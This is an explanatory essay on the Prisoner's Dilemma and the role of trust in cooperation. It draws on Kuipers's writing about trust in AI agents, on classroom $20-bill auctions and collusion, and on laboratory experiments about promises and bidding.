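# Trustworthiness, the Prisoner's Dilemma and Cooperation between Artificial Agents

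## What is the Prisoner's Dilemma, and where does trust come in?

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a game for two players in which each gains by betraying the other, yet both do better if neither betrays than if both do. It belongs to game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, usually get the credit for discovering it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), they persuaded two colleagues in early 1950 to play such a game a hundred times. The mathematician Albert Tucker added the story about prisoners to explain the idea to psychologists.

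In the story, a prosecutor holds two accomplices in separate cells and invites each to testify against the other. If only one testifies, that one goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both testify, both serve a medium sentence, and if both keep silent, both serve a short one. Keeping silent is called *cooperating* (with the accomplice, not the prosecutor), and testifying is called *defecting*.

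### The payoffs

Prison terms are awkward to work with because smaller numbers are better. Benjamin Kuipers, in *AI and Society*, uses rewards instead. Kuipers is a computer scientist at the University of Michigan who writes about ethics for AI systems, and in his version two partners work together to earn something:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | you 3, partner 3 | you 0, partner 5 |
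| **You defect** | you 5, partner 0 | you 1, partner 1 |

Each of the four payoffs has a standard letter. T, the temptation, is what a player gets for defecting alone (5). R, the reward, is what each player gets when both cooperate (3). P, the punishment, is what each gets when both defect (1). S, the sucker's payoff, is what a player gets for cooperating alone (0).

If your partner cooperates, you get 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If your partner defects, you get 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. You therefore do better by defecting whatever your partner does, and the same is true for your partner. Game theorists call a choice that beats every alternative, whatever the others do, a *dominant strategy*. You can work this out without distrusting your partner or knowing how they think because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, each player has to know only its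 own payoffs.

Confidence in your partner is not, by itself, a reason to cooperate in a *one-shot game*, one played once, with no later consequences. If your partner will cooperate with probability p, then cooperating brings you 3p on average and defecting brings you 5p + (1 − p), which is 4p + 1. The advantage of defecting is therefore p + 1, which is positive for every p and grows as p grows, so the surer you are that your partner will cooperate, the more you gain by defecting.

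A *Nash equilibrium*, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. In the table, if both players cooperate, either can raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting. If only one cooperates, that player can raise its payoff from 0 to 1 by defecting. If both defect, a player that switches to cooperating lowers its payoff from 1 to 0. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, and it gives each player 1 when both could have had 3.

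Hofstadter (1985), who mailed a cash version of the game to twenty friends, thought it a pity that two logical players should miss out on $3 each. Neither player can wish it had cooperated, since cooperating while the other defected would have earned it nothing. Both regret the combination of their choices, which neither controlled.

The order T > R > P > S makes the game a Prisoner's Dilemma, and the exact numbers matter little. Axelrod (2000), a political scientist known for his work on cooperation, notes that theorists usually add another condition, 2R > T + S. It holds in the table, where 2R is 6 and T + S is 5. The condition rules out games in which the players would do better by taking turns exploiting each other. If T were 7, two players who alternated between defector and victim would average 3.5 each per round, more than the 3 they get from steady cooperation. The word "cooperate"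 would then no longer fit, because the best joint outcome would require one player to defect in each round.

Ordinary trade meets both conditions. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bill owns a blue cap and Rose a red one, and each prefers the other's color. Suppose each values their own cap at 1 and the other's at 3. If they swap, each has 3, and if both keep their caps, each has 1. If only one of them hands over a cap, that person has 0 and the other has 4. Any market in which people hand over goods has to overcome this problem.

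### What the numbers stand for

The payoffs are each player's ranking of the outcomes by preference, not dollars or years in jail (Hausman, 2015, *Taking the Prisoner's Dilemma seriously*). A preference can reflect money, guilt, the partner's welfare, the fate of strangers or anything else, so the players don't have to be selfish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives the example of two saints who care nothing for themselves, one raising money to feed children in Calcutta and the other to feed children in Bogotá. They can be in a Prisoner's Dilemma when both apply to the same donor.

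Many situations whose monetary payoffs fit the dilemma are therefore not dilemmas. Suppose the table's payoffs are in dollars and each player values the partner's dollars at 75 cents each. Mutual cooperation is then worth 3 + 2.25 = 5.25 to each player, while defecting against a cooperator is worth only 5. Cooperating against a defector is worth 3.75, and mutual defection 1.75, so cooperation is dominant. If the players value each other's dollars at 10 cents, the payoffs keep their original order and the situation is still a dilemma. Arbital, an online reference work, lists the assumptions the jail story needs to qualify as a dilemma: the prisoners care nothing for each other, for honor or for reputation, and no mob boss will kill whoever talks.

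Readers find those assumptions hard to keep in mind, so Yudkowsky's *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* (2008) replaces the accomplice with a machine that wants only paperclips and feels nothing when betrayed. The human player has lives at stake and no sympathy for the machine. Defecting while the machine cooperates then seems *right* as well as advantageous, which is the preference the table describes.

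Experimenters can set the prizes in a game but not the payoffs, which also depend on what else the players care about. Binmore (2006), in *Why do people cooperate?*, reports that somewhat more than half of laboratory subjects cooperate the first time they play. One explanation is that they care about more than the money. Binmore, a game theorist, prefers the explanation that people bring in habits from daily life, where they meet the same partners again, and drop those habits as they learn the game. Surveys of experiments on a related many-player game, in which people pay into a common pot, found that about 90 percent of players ended up contributing nothing. This is hard to explain if people have a large and fixed concern for others. It would fit people who cooperate as long as they expect others to, and stop when others let them down.

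Outside the laboratory, people use the label even more loosely. Northcott and Alexandrova (2015), in *Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't explain much*, complain that writers call a price war between two gas stations a Prisoner's Dilemma without showing that the differences between the two do not matter. *The continued misuse of the Prisoner's Dilemma* concerns a dispute over whether the label fits a classroom auction of a $20 bill. Northcott and Alexandrova add that another game often fits better, such as the Stag Hunt, in which hunters can bring down a stag only by working together. Lowering T from 5 to 2 turns the table into a game of that type. A player who is sure its partner will cooperate then does best by cooperating too, so assurance is all the players need. In a real Prisoner's Dilemma, assurance is not enough, because such a player still gains by defecting.

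### Trust and trustworthiness

So each side needs both to expect cooperation and to be a partner that cooperates. Kuipers's *Trust and Cooperation* (2022) defines an *agent* as anything, natural or artificial, that perceives its surroundings, builds an internal picture of them and acts to pursue its goals. *Cooperation* is two or more agents acting together for a common purpose or benefit. Internet routers that pass data along for one another don't meet this definition, because they have too little freedom to decide anything.

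Kuipers uses a definition of *trust* that the management researcher Denise Rousseau and her colleagues published in 1998. Trust is a state of mind that includes "the intention to accept vulnerability" and rests on "positive expectations of the intentions or behavior of another". In the game, a player who cooperates accepts vulnerability, since its payoff may be 0. The player trusts its partner if it cooperates because it expects the partner not to take advantage. *Trustworthiness* means reliably doing one's part when someone has accepted that vulnerability, even though betrayal would bring a higher payoff at that moment.

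The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* calls trust an attitude and trustworthiness a property, and either can occur without the other. A commenter on *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* tells a story, perhaps too neat to be true, in which a mother and daughter play for M&M's at a university open day. The mother proposes that they both cooperate. The daughter does, but the mother defects, eats all five sweets and tells the girl that you can't trust anybody. The daughter trusted a partner who was not trustworthy. The reverse happens when a new online seller would ship every order but has no customers because nobody will pay a stranger in advance.

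Both ideas differ from plain reliability. Kuipers counts on his climbing rope to hold him, but the rope makes no decisions and cannot take advantage of him. The philosopher Annette Baier, whose account the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, distinguishes trust from reliance by how we react when let down. We can feel betrayed by a person we trusted, but only disappointed by a broken alarm clock. Kuipers holds that relying on an AI's decisions is, for now, like relying on the rope. That seems right for a program that scores loan applications, but less so for one that bargains on its owner's behalf, since it may be able to benefit its owner at a partner's expense.

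Coerced compliance is different again, and it requires no trust. Suppose a court fines every defector 3. Defecting now brings 2 against a cooperator and −2 against another defector, while cooperating still brings 3 and 0 in the same cases. Cooperation is dominant, so a player can count on even a completely unscrupulous partner to cooperate. That cooperation is no evidence of how the partner would behave without the court.

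Philosophers disagree about whether someone who behaves well for the sake of future business counts as trustworthy. Russell Hardin thought so. On his account, a trustworthy person takes your interests into account because they benefit from keeping the relationship going. Baier required goodwill. A definition based on conduct leaves the motive open, so it covers both a merchant who would never consider fraud and one who passes up a profitable fraud today to keep next year's orders.

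If the payoffs already include everything an agent cares about, then an agent that cares enough about keeping faith is not in a Prisoner's Dilemma, however much money it could make by cheating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats "solutions" of this kind as a change of subject, which is correct as a point about definitions. But whether agents can become like this, or be built this way, is a practical question, and Kuipers himself proposes adding a reward for trustworthiness to the payoffs. When people say that betrayal "would pay", they usually mean in money or some other material gain, and in that sense a trustworthy agent can face the temptation and decline it.

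### The argument

Kuipers (2018), in *How Can We Trust a Robot?*, puts the case for trustworthiness in a few short steps: a society gains resources through cooperation, cooperation requires trust, and trust implies vulnerability. Spelled out as premises, with the last step made explicit, the argument runs like this:

1. Cooperation brings gains that the parties cannot get separately.
2. Cooperation exposes each party to betrayal by the others.
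3. An agent accepts that exposure only where it does not expect betrayal.
4. The expectation lasts only if it is mostly correct.

Therefore agents can go on securing the gains of cooperation only if they can mostly be relied on not to betray a partner.

The table supplies the first two premises. The gain is the increase from 1 to 3, and the exposure is the risk of getting 0. The third is easier to see if the players can opt out. In the optional Prisoner's Dilemma, each player may decline to play and take a payoff between P and R, say 2. If the chance of meeting a cooperator is p, a player who intends to cooperate expects 3p from entering, which is more than 2 only if p is above two thirds. If everyone expects the others to defect, nobody enters, and the players lose the deals they could have made. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes experiments by John Orbell and Robyn Dawes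 in which people earned more on average when they could opt out. Those who intended to cooperate gained from the option, while those who intended to defect generally lost.

The premise has exceptions. An agent under coercion can accept a partner it would otherwise expect to cheat. Parents sometimes lend a teenager the car while half expecting trouble, hoping that being trusted will teach responsibility. Neither case looks like a general basis for dealings between strangers.

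The fourth premise is a claim about learning. Binmore quotes an American tax commissioner on a survey that found the share of people who thought it acceptable to cheat on their taxes had risen from 11 to 17 percent in five years. The commissioner said that people who comply see others cheating and in time "feel like chumps." One survey and an official's interpretation of it are weak evidence, though the decline of contributions in laboratory experiments suggests the same thing. The premise also assumes that the next partner hears about a betrayal. A swindler who finds a new victim each time can profit for years, because other people's honesty sustains the victims' trust.

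Even if all four premises hold, the argument shows only that trustworthiness is necessary for lasting cooperation. It does not give any individual agent a reason to be trustworthy, since an agent does best in a single round when it is trusted and defects. Repeating the game can provide such a reason if the players care enough about future rounds.

People and companies now use software agents to buy goods, negotiate terms and divide tasks among other agents. Each of these jobs can require an agent to commit money, information or effort before it knows whether another agent will do its part.

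## How does auctioning a $20 bill show the same problem?

Each year the economist Daniel Hamermesh picked eight students from his introductory class of 500 and auctioned a $20 bill to them. They could talk first and agree on a price, but each then wrote down a bid in secret. The highest bid won. If several students tied for highest, they shared the difference between $20 and what Hamermesh called their joint bid. He described the 2009 auction on the *New York Times*'s Freakonomics blog. Robert Murphy, an economist who ran a similar exercise with his own students, quotes that account in *Most Days, It's Embarrassing To Be an Economist* (2009), a post on his blog Consulting by RPM.

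The eight students agreed to bid one cent each, expecting to get $2.49 apiece. Seven kept the agreement, but the eighth, Ashley, bid five cents and collected $19.95. The other seven booed her, while Hamermesh led the rest of the class in applause.

The students were like firms that agree to fix a price. Economists call this *collusion*, meaning cooperation among some parties at the expense of others. Here, Hamermesh would have borne the loss by selling a $20 bill for a cent.

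### Why the agreement falls apart

Suppose tied winners split the $20 and together pay the bid once. If all eight students bid a cent, they share $19.99, or about $2.50 each. A student who expects the other seven to bid a cent can bid two cents, win alone and keep $19.98.

Agreeing on a higher price doesn't help. If all eight students plan to bid two cents, a bid of three cents wins $19.97. When everyone bids b dollars, each student gets (20 − b)/8 dollars, while a student who bids one cent more gets 20 − b − 0.01. Bidding a cent more is therefore more profitable at every common bid up to $19.98. At $19.99, the eight students share a one-cent profit, and a student who raised the bid to $20 would gain nothing. In a Nash equilibrium, either everyone bids $19.99 or at least two students bid $20.

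Hamermesh's figure of $2.49 fits a different rule better. A commenter on *The continued misuse of the Prisoner's Dilemma* noticed that "joint bid" could also mean the sum of the tied bids, so that every tied winner pays in full. Eight bids of a cent would then cost the group eight cents and leave $19.92, or exactly $2.49 each. Under this rule, eight students who all bid $5 would owe $40 for a $20 bill, so each would rather win alone at $5.01, and the bidding still ends near $20. In equilibrium, one student bids $19.99 or $20 and at least one other bids a cent less, which keeps the winner from bidding lower.

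Two commenters on the same post say that Hamermesh gave $17.50 as the expected outcome. One of them correctly objects that anybody could then win by bidding $17.51. With tied winners paying once, eight bids of $17.50 bring each student 31 cents, while a lone bid of $17.51 brings $2.49. However, $17.50 is the most a defector would pay to break the original one-cent agreement. A student who wins alone at that price keeps $2.50, slightly more than the $2.49875 from honoring the agreement, but at $17.51 the student would do slightly worse than by honoring it. Hamermesh may have had this limit in mind, but it applies only to breaking the original agreement, and the students have no reason to stop bidding there.

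### How far is it a Prisoner's Dilemma?

Strictly speaking, the full auction isn't a Prisoner's Dilemma, because it has no dominant strategy. The students could choose from about two thousand bids, and none is best whatever the others do. For example, two cents is the best reply to seven bids of one cent, but $5.01 is the best reply to a top bid of $5.

A dilemma does appear if each student can choose only between the agreed bid of one cent and one particular higher bid. The table shows each student's payoff when tied winners pay once. A student who bids one cent while someone else bids higher gets nothing, so S is always 0.

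| Higher bid | T: one student bids it alone | R: all eight bid $0.01 | P: all eight bid the higher amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.02 | $19.98 | $2.49875 | $2.4975 |
| $10.00 | $10.00 | $2.49875 | $1.25 |
| $17.50 | $2.50 | $2.49875 | $0.3125 |
| $19.99 | $0.01 | $2.49875 | $0.00125 |

If the alternative to bidding one cent is bidding two, the higher bid is dominant. A student who is alone in bidding two cents gains $19.98. If others also bid two cents, the student gets a share, whereas a bid of one cent would win nothing. The payoffs are in the order of a Prisoner's Dilemma, T > R > P > S, but mutual defection does practically no harm, since each of the eight students loses only an eighth of a cent. If the alternative is $10, the temptation is smaller, and mutual defection costs each student half of what they would have gained by cooperating. If it is $19.99, there is no temptation to defect,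 and the game is a kind of Stag Hunt.

The serious loss to the group comes from a long chain of overbids. Each one costs the group a cent and benefits the bidder, until the $19.99 they could have shared has shrunk to one cent. When everyone bids once, in secret, the students can only work through these overbids in their heads. A student might reason that bidding two cents is never worse than bidding one cent and sometimes better, so nobody will bid one cent. Three cents is then never worse than two, and nearly two thousand such steps lead to a bid of $19.99. Seven of Hamermesh's students either didn't take the first step in this reasoning or took it and kept their word anyway.

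Ashley's bid cost the group only four cents. The eight collected $19.95, and they would have collected $19.99 if everyone had kept the agreement. But her seven partners lost about $17.49 between them, and she gained about $17.45. If every tied winner had to pay in full, keeping the agreement would have earned the group $19.92, so her bid raised the total by three cents.

In Kuipers's two-player table, the pair's joint payoff falls by a sixth when only one player defects. In the auction, however, a group of students who played every week could take turns exploiting the others and do only about a cent worse than if they always cooperated.

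The auction shows how exposed each party to an agreement can be. You have to trust seven other students instead of the one partner in the two-player game, and any one of them can reduce your payoff to zero. If each student independently keeps the agreement nine times out of ten, all eight keep it only 43 percent of the time. Secrecy also matters, because if the bids were open and the students could raise them, the other seven could answer a five-cent bid with six cents, and breaking the agreement would gain a student very little.

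### Auctions without an agreement

Wikiversity's *Economic Classroom Experiments/The Twenty-Pound Auction* describes how Todd Kaplan auctioned a £20 note at a teaching conference in Bristol in 2007. The bids were sealed, he broke ties at random, and he didn't invite the audience to collude. He received twenty bids, and the highest was £20.01, from someone who said they added the extra penny for fun. Theory predicts a winning price of £19.99 or £20, and Kaplan takes the result as support. However, only seven bids were above £17.50, so most of the audience bid well below the predicted price, and the seller needed only one person to bid near it.

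The rule on ties can remove the temptation to outbid the others. In *Framing effects on bidding behavior in experimental first-price sealed-bid money auctions*, Skillman and Vernarelli (2016) auctioned $60 to students and promised every tied winner the full difference between $60 and the bid. If everyone bids a cent, everyone gets $59.99, and a student who bids two cents instead gets a cent less. Any common bid is an equilibrium, so to bid low, students need only be confident that the others will too.

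They had no way to get that confidence. They bid individually through a website, knowing only that they faced at least 29 others. The 54 students who had understood all the instructions bid $45.43 on average. About 28 percent bid $59 or more. A high bid was sensible for anyone who expected others to bid high. These students gave up most of the money in a game where betraying an agreement would have gained them nothing, which suggests that a lack of assurance is part of the problem in such auctions. Hamermesh's students could try to reassure one another by talking, but they also had a reason to doubt what they heard.

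### The same lesson with cards

Murphy's exercise makes defection more costly to the group. He showed a class of about 20 students $50 in cash and asked each to write C or D on a slip of paper. He left the room for ten minutes so that they could make a plan, and promised never to reveal who had written D. The payments were:

| Number of Ds | Each student who wrote D | Each student who wrote C | Total paid |
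|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | $2.50 | $50 |
| 1 | $40 | $0 | $40 |
| 2 | $15 | $0 | $30 |
| 3 | $8 | $0 | $24 |
| 4 or more | $0 | $0 | $0 |

If nobody else writes D, writing it gets you $40 instead of $2.50. If one other student writes D, you get $15 instead of nothing, and if two others do, you get $8 instead of nothing. If three or more others do, you get nothing either way. Writing D is never worse and sometimes better, which makes it *weakly dominant*. Murphy points out that the game is therefore not a true Prisoner's Dilemma.

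The weakness creates an equilibrium in which the students get paid. Murphy used to set this as a bonus exam question. The answer is that exactly three students write D. Each of the three gets $8 and would get nothing by switching to C. Any other student who switched to D would be the fourth and would still get nothing. With four or more Ds, nobody can gain by switching either, but Murphy keeps his money.

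A class that found this solution would not need to trust anyone to resist temptation. It would still have to choose the three, and if it drew lots, each student would get $1.20 on average, less than half of what full cooperation pays. The arrangement is also fragile because the 17 students left out lose nothing by writing D. One who feels resentful, or who suspects that a chosen student will forget, can ruin it.

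Murphy recalls that he rarely, if ever, had to pay out. He then switched the prize from cash to points on the next exam. On Consulting by RPM, he writes that after the switch everyone in just about every class wrote C. In *Clever, Cooperating Undergrads*, on Mises Wire, he gives a lower figure, saying he believed everyone had cooperated in two out of four classes. He kept no exact figures, so the safest conclusion is that full cooperation became much more common with points.

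He suggests that students felt worse about taking points from friends, and reports that football players threatened to beat up defectors. Guilt would make the students more trustworthy, whereas a credible threat works like a court's fine. The promise of secrecy should have weakened the threat, since nobody would officially learn who had written D.

One class found a cleverer solution. While Murphy was out of the room, the students swapped slips, so that each wrote a letter on a paper bearing someone else's name. Writing D could then win points only for the person named on the slip. It could never help the writer and might forfeit the shared prize for everyone, so C became weakly dominant. Murphy noticed that nobody looked nervous as he opened the slips. Unlike the promise made by Hamermesh's eight, the swap was what game theorists call a *commitment*, an arrangement that fixes a party's later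 choice, or changes the payoffs, so that others can count on that choice.

Holt and Capra's card game in *Classroom Games* is a true two-player Prisoner's Dilemma. Each student has a red card and a black card, and plays one before learning who the partner is. Playing red adds $2 to the student's own earnings, while playing black adds $3 to the partner's. Each student earns $3 if both play black and $2 if both play red. If only one plays red, that student earns $5 and the partner earns nothing. A student therefore earns $2 more by playing red, whatever the partner plays.

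In one class, 17 percent of the choices were black, the cooperative card. Holt and Capra then raised the value of a black card to the partner from $3 to $8. This raised the payoff from mutual cooperation from $3 to $8 but left the advantage of playing red at $2, and the share of black cards rose to 58 percent. In another class, they kept the gain from mutual cooperation at $1 but raised the advantage of defecting from $2 to $7, and cooperation fell from 22 to 11 percent. The earnings were hypothetical, except that one student, picked at random, received a tenth of theirs in cash. Each result comes from a single class, and the students had already practiced with the old payoffs before they played with the new ones. But the results suggest that people consider the joint gain from cooperating as well as the temptation to defect, even though red is the dominant choice throughout. If so, how often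 students break the agreement in a game like Hamermesh's should depend on the stakes and on the rule for ties.

### When the runner-up also pays

Hamermesh's auction is easy to confuse with another classroom auction of a banknote. In *The Dollar Auction game*, Shubik (1971) proposed selling a dollar in open bidding where the second-highest bidder also pays but receives nothing. Max Bazerman, a professor at Harvard Business School, runs this auction every year with a $20 bill, according to INOMICS's *Can you sell a $20 Bill for $200?*.

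Michael James on Money's *A Tricky Auction* (2009) shows how the bidding gets past $20. Bob has bid $18 and Alice $19. If Bob stops, he loses $18, so he bids $20, hoping to break even. Alice would now lose $19 if she stopped, but only $1 if she bid $21 and Bob gave up. Once she bids $21, Bob faces a loss of $20 and has the same reason to continue. If he stops then, the seller collects $41 for a $20 bill.

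Conversable Economist's *Martin Shubik's Dollar Auction Game* (2011) likens the game to the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the two are similar in that each step looks sensible to the person taking it, yet both people end up worse off. But Bob and Alice haven't broken any agreement. They keep bidding to avoid losing money they have already put at risk, and the exercise shows how conflicts escalate. Hamermesh's losing bidders pay nothing and each bids only once, so they never face this problem.

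Bidders who reason it through don't fall into the trap either. Shubik conjectured that the auction could be expected to raise more than the prize is worth. Ødegaard and Zheng (2017) proved in *Multilateral Deescalation in the Dollar Auction* that expected revenue doesn't exceed the prize's value in any equilibrium. When a class pays $41 for $20, at least one bidder has probably misjudged when the other would stop. In Hamermesh's auction, by contrast, the price climbs toward $20 because every bidder reasons correctly.

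### How the number of players matters

Classroom demonstrations have no control group, and the teacher usually wants a particular result. Dufwenberg and Gneezy (2000), in *Price competition and market concentration*, ran a game much like Hamermesh's under controlled conditions, except that players bid down instead of up. Each player chose a whole number from 2 to 100, as if setting a price. The player with the lowest number won that many points, tied winners split them, and everyone else got nothing. Two players who both choose 100 get 50 points each, but either can get 99 by choosing 99 instead. The incentive to undercut continues down to 2, the only equilibrium, whether there are two players or four.

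The players were students in the Netherlands, with twelve in each session, and 100 points were worth 5 guilders, or about $3. Each session had ten rounds. In every round the experimenters randomly matched the students into groups of two, three or four and wrote all the bids on a blackboard. Changing the groups let the students learn the game without building a relationship with one partner. The students could not make agreements.

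In the first round the bids looked much the same whatever the group size. By the tenth they did not:

| Players per group | Average winning bid in round 10 (two sessions) | Average total earnings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.8 and 36.0 | 138 points |
| 3 | 5.3 and 3.2 | 43 points |
| 4 | 2.0 and 2.4 | 48 points |

Two students who always chose 100 would have earned 500 points each over ten rounds, and two in equilibrium would have earned 10 each. The students in pairs were far from both outcomes. Because the same twelve people kept meeting, Dufwenberg and Gneezy worried that some might have bid high to build a reputation, so they also ran sessions with pairs drawn from a pool of 24. Winning bids in the tenth round of those sessions were lower, at 20.5 and 24.3, but still far above 2. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* lists four other studies of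 price competition, from 1963 to 2012, that also found markets with two sellers less competitive and more profitable.

In one session with groups of four, an attempt at cooperation failed. A student bid 100 in each of the first three rounds, apparently to signal willingness to cooperate. Others joined in, and by the fifth round half of the twelve students were bidding 100. The average winning bid rose from 6.3 in the first round to 28 in the sixth. But a high bid earns nothing if any of the other three players bids lower, and by the tenth round the average winning bid had fallen to 2.4.

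Dufwenberg and Gneezy suggest why the number of bidders matters so much. Suppose each rival has a 5 percent chance of bidding 100 for no good reason, and otherwise bids 2. Against one rival, a bid of 2 earns 1.05 points on average and a bid of 99 earns 4.95, so a player does better by bidding high. Against two rivals, a bid of 99 wins only if both bid 100, which happens once in 400 times, so it earns 0.25 points on average, while a bid of 2 earns 0.70. A small chance that a rival will bid high is therefore enough to discourage low bids between two players, but it has much less effect when several rivals must all bid high.

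They offer this as an illustration, not as a prediction of the actual bids. It fits the calculation for the eight students, where even fairly reliable partners are unlikely to all keep an agreement. It also shows that high prices need not come from trustworthiness. For example, a player who chooses 99 hoping that the rival will choose 100 is trying to undercut the rival.

### Promises with and without a way to share

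Hamermesh's students could make promises, unlike Dufwenberg and Gneezy's. Agranov and Yariv (2017), in *Collusion through Communication in Auctions*, tested how much promises achieve. They recruited 388 people for auctions with two bidders each. The item was worth a different random amount to each bidder, between 0 and 100 points (a point was one cent), and bidders knew only their own value. The winner paid their own bid in some sessions and the loser's bid in others. The loser got nothing from the auction.

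Some pairs bid without communicating. Others could exchange any messages before bidding, and a third group could also send each other money once they knew the result. No one had to keep to a stated bid or make a promised payment. In most sessions, the experimenters randomly re-paired people for each of ten auctions. They analyzed the later auctions, after people had learned the game, and counted a sale as collusive if the price was two points or less.

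| | Collusive sales, winner pays own bid | Collusive sales, winner pays loser's bid | Seller's average revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No talk | under 2% | under 2% | 50.2 and 48.3 |
| Talk | under 14% | under 23% | 36.5 and 28.3 |
| Talk and payments | 71% | 79% | 8.7 and 8.0 |

Talk alone had a modest effect. Most pairs didn't discuss anything relevant to the auction, and those who announced a bid often planned to bid more than they said. This is understandable, because a low price benefits only the winner, so anyone who agreed to lose would have been helping a stranger for nothing in return.

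The option to send money after the auction should not change how selfish players bid. The winner gains nothing by sending it, so a bidder who foresees this has no reason to bid low. Yet people who won at a collusive price sent a substantial payment in 85 percent of cases in auctions where the winner paid their own bid, and in 77 percent where the winner paid the loser's bid. The most common payment was exactly half the profit. Winners seldom sent anything when the price was higher.

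Splitting the profit equally also removes most of the reasons to cheat before the split. If both bidders expect half of the winner's profit, both want the item to go to whoever values it more, at the lowest possible price. Neither benefits from exaggerating how much they value the item or from secretly bidding higher. Bidders who announced a bid kept to it 92 percent of the time when the winner paid their own bid, and 83 percent when the winner paid the loser's. Agranov and Yariv show that this depends on an equal split. If winners usually kept more than half, each bidder would want to win and would have a reason to overstate the item's value to them.

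The temptation remains, but it now comes after the sale. The loser accepts vulnerability by bidding low, and the winner is trustworthy if it pays the loser when it could keep everything. Most winners paid, and not because they expected to meet the same partner again. The pattern held in the last auction, and the results were statistically indistinguishable in extra sessions where nobody met the same partner twice. However, the profits at stake were less than a dollar per auction, and it is easier to be generous with small sums than with large ones.

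The results don't carry over directly to the eight students. Hamermesh's rule automatically divided the gain among tied winners, so everyone stood to gain from an agreement to bid low, and talking might do more for the students than it did for Agranov and Yariv's pairs. But the students needed eight people to keep their word instead of two. A commenter on *The continued misuse of the Prisoner’s Dilemma* proposed that they appoint one person to bid a cent and divide the money afterwards. This is close to what Agranov and Yariv's bidders did, and it would work only if the other seven didn't bid and the winner shared the money.

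Real companies have colluded in this way. Agranov and Yariv cite an American court case about electrical work at Raleigh-Durham Airport, in which the contractors discussed their bids beforehand and chose a firm called A-A-A to bid lowest. A-A-A won the contract, did the work, received its final payment and only then paid the others. By then the others could no longer underbid it, but they could refuse to stand aside for it on another job, which local contractors often have reason to expect.

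## Did the student who broke the agreement play well?

Hamermesh praised Ashley as "the only one who understood the game." Silas Barta disagreed in *The continued misuse of the Prisoner’s Dilemma* on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality. In his view, she was lucky that nobody had bid six cents, and she had shown everyone in the room that trusting her was a bad idea. Murphy agreed with Barta the next day on Consulting by RPM. He argued that you can work out which bid pays best against the other bids, but that this is no reason to applaud the person who makes it.

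Barta's objection is about prudence: Ashley may have lost more than she won. Murphy's would still apply if she got away with it.

### The game on the board

If only the money from the auction counts, Ashley did better by bidding five cents than she would have by keeping the agreement, because a one-cent bid is never more profitable than a five-cent bid. Barta is right that she was lucky, but keeping her word would have earned her money only if all seven partners had kept theirs, which would have taken at least as much luck.

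Her choice of five cents was less impressive. Two cents would have earned her three cents more, as it turned out, but a higher bid would have been safer when she had to choose. If she thought there was a 5 percent chance that the highest rival bid would fall between six and 99 cents, she would have done better on average by bidding $1. As a commenter on Barta's post points out, which bid wins depends on what the others do, so winning is poor evidence of understanding.

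The seven one-cent bids aren't good evidence of misunderstanding either. In *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?* (1993), Frank, Gilovich and Regan had students play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma for real money and used a questionnaire to check that the students understood the payoffs. The students met and talked in groups of three, then each went to a separate room and chose whether to cooperate with each of the other two. The experimenters added a random amount to each student's total payment so that nobody could work out who had defected.

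When the rules barred promises, economics majors defected 71.8 percent of the time and other students 47.3 percent. When the rules allowed promises, the rates were 28.6 and 25.9 percent. Giving students more time to talk, without allowing promises, had a much smaller effect. In the recorded conversations, every student promised to cooperate. So most students kept a promise that nobody could enforce, even though they knew they would earn more by breaking it. But keeping it cost them only a dollar per game, while Ashley would have given up more than $17.

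Concern for her partners' earnings was unlikely to stop Ashley from breaking the agreement. Her bid mostly moved money from them to her, so if tied winners pay once, she would have had to value each of their dollars at about 99.8 cents for keeping the agreement to be the better choice. In Kuipers's two-player table, 67 cents is enough. If her partners deliberately kept the agreement despite the same temptation, they probably cared about the promise itself or about what the others would think of them.

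### After the auction

Barta's main point is that the students were also playing a larger game, in which people remember what you did. If each of Ashley's seven partners later turned down one deal worth $2.50 to her, she would lose $17.50, about five cents more than she gained by breaking the agreement.

Nobody reported what happened to Ashley afterwards, and the stories in the comments on Barta's post give mixed evidence about whether reputation matters in these games. One commenter had ethics students play anonymously for candy. Everyone could see who got ten pieces and who got none, but this didn't appear to affect how they played. Another took part in a team-building exercise at work with five tables of eight people. At four tables, everyone cooperated in every round. At the fifth, two people defected by mistake and were deeply embarrassed. The commenter thought people cooperated because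 they wanted the approval of the trainers and managers. Hamermesh, who was in charge of Ashley's class, approved of her defection, so she may have gained standing with him while losing it with her partners.

She may not have lost much of her partners' goodwill either. Poker players don't hold a bluff against each other after the game, and another commenter guessed that students in such a class know the auction is a game too. But the booing suggests some of her partners took the agreement more seriously, unless they were joking.

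One commenter proposed that Ashley could repair the damage by spending $17.45 on her partners, perhaps by buying everyone a beer, and still come out a cent ahead of where the agreement would have left her. Barta replied that the class had 500 students, but the commenter had only the seven partners in mind. The size of the class could hurt Ashley because it gave her hundreds of witnesses, but it could also help her because most of them would probably never deal with her.

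Barta had a better answer. If Ashley repaid less than her partners had lost, they would still be worse off because of her, and if she repaid all of it, she would only restore the original deal. Splitting the $19.95 eight ways would indeed give each student the $2.49 they had expected. But people sometimes forgive a debt for less than its full value. If an apology and a dollar's worth of candy satisfied each partner, Ashley would still have $12.95. Barta thought a reputation is much harder to repair than to damage, which is plausible, but neither he nor the commenter had evidence about these students.

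Someone also suggested in the comments that one student should agree to the low price, bid higher and then share the winnings equally. This would protect the group, because a five-cent bid beats anyone who sneaks in a bid of two cents. So Ashley's partners had not necessarily lost anything until she decided what to do with the money.

### Was the exercise misleading?

Several commenters defended Hamermesh, saying he wanted to show why price-fixing agreements are unstable. The auction shows the temptation to cheat, but Barta complained that it leaves out how markets actually make collusion difficult. Companies that fix prices usually deal with one another again and can punish a cheat.

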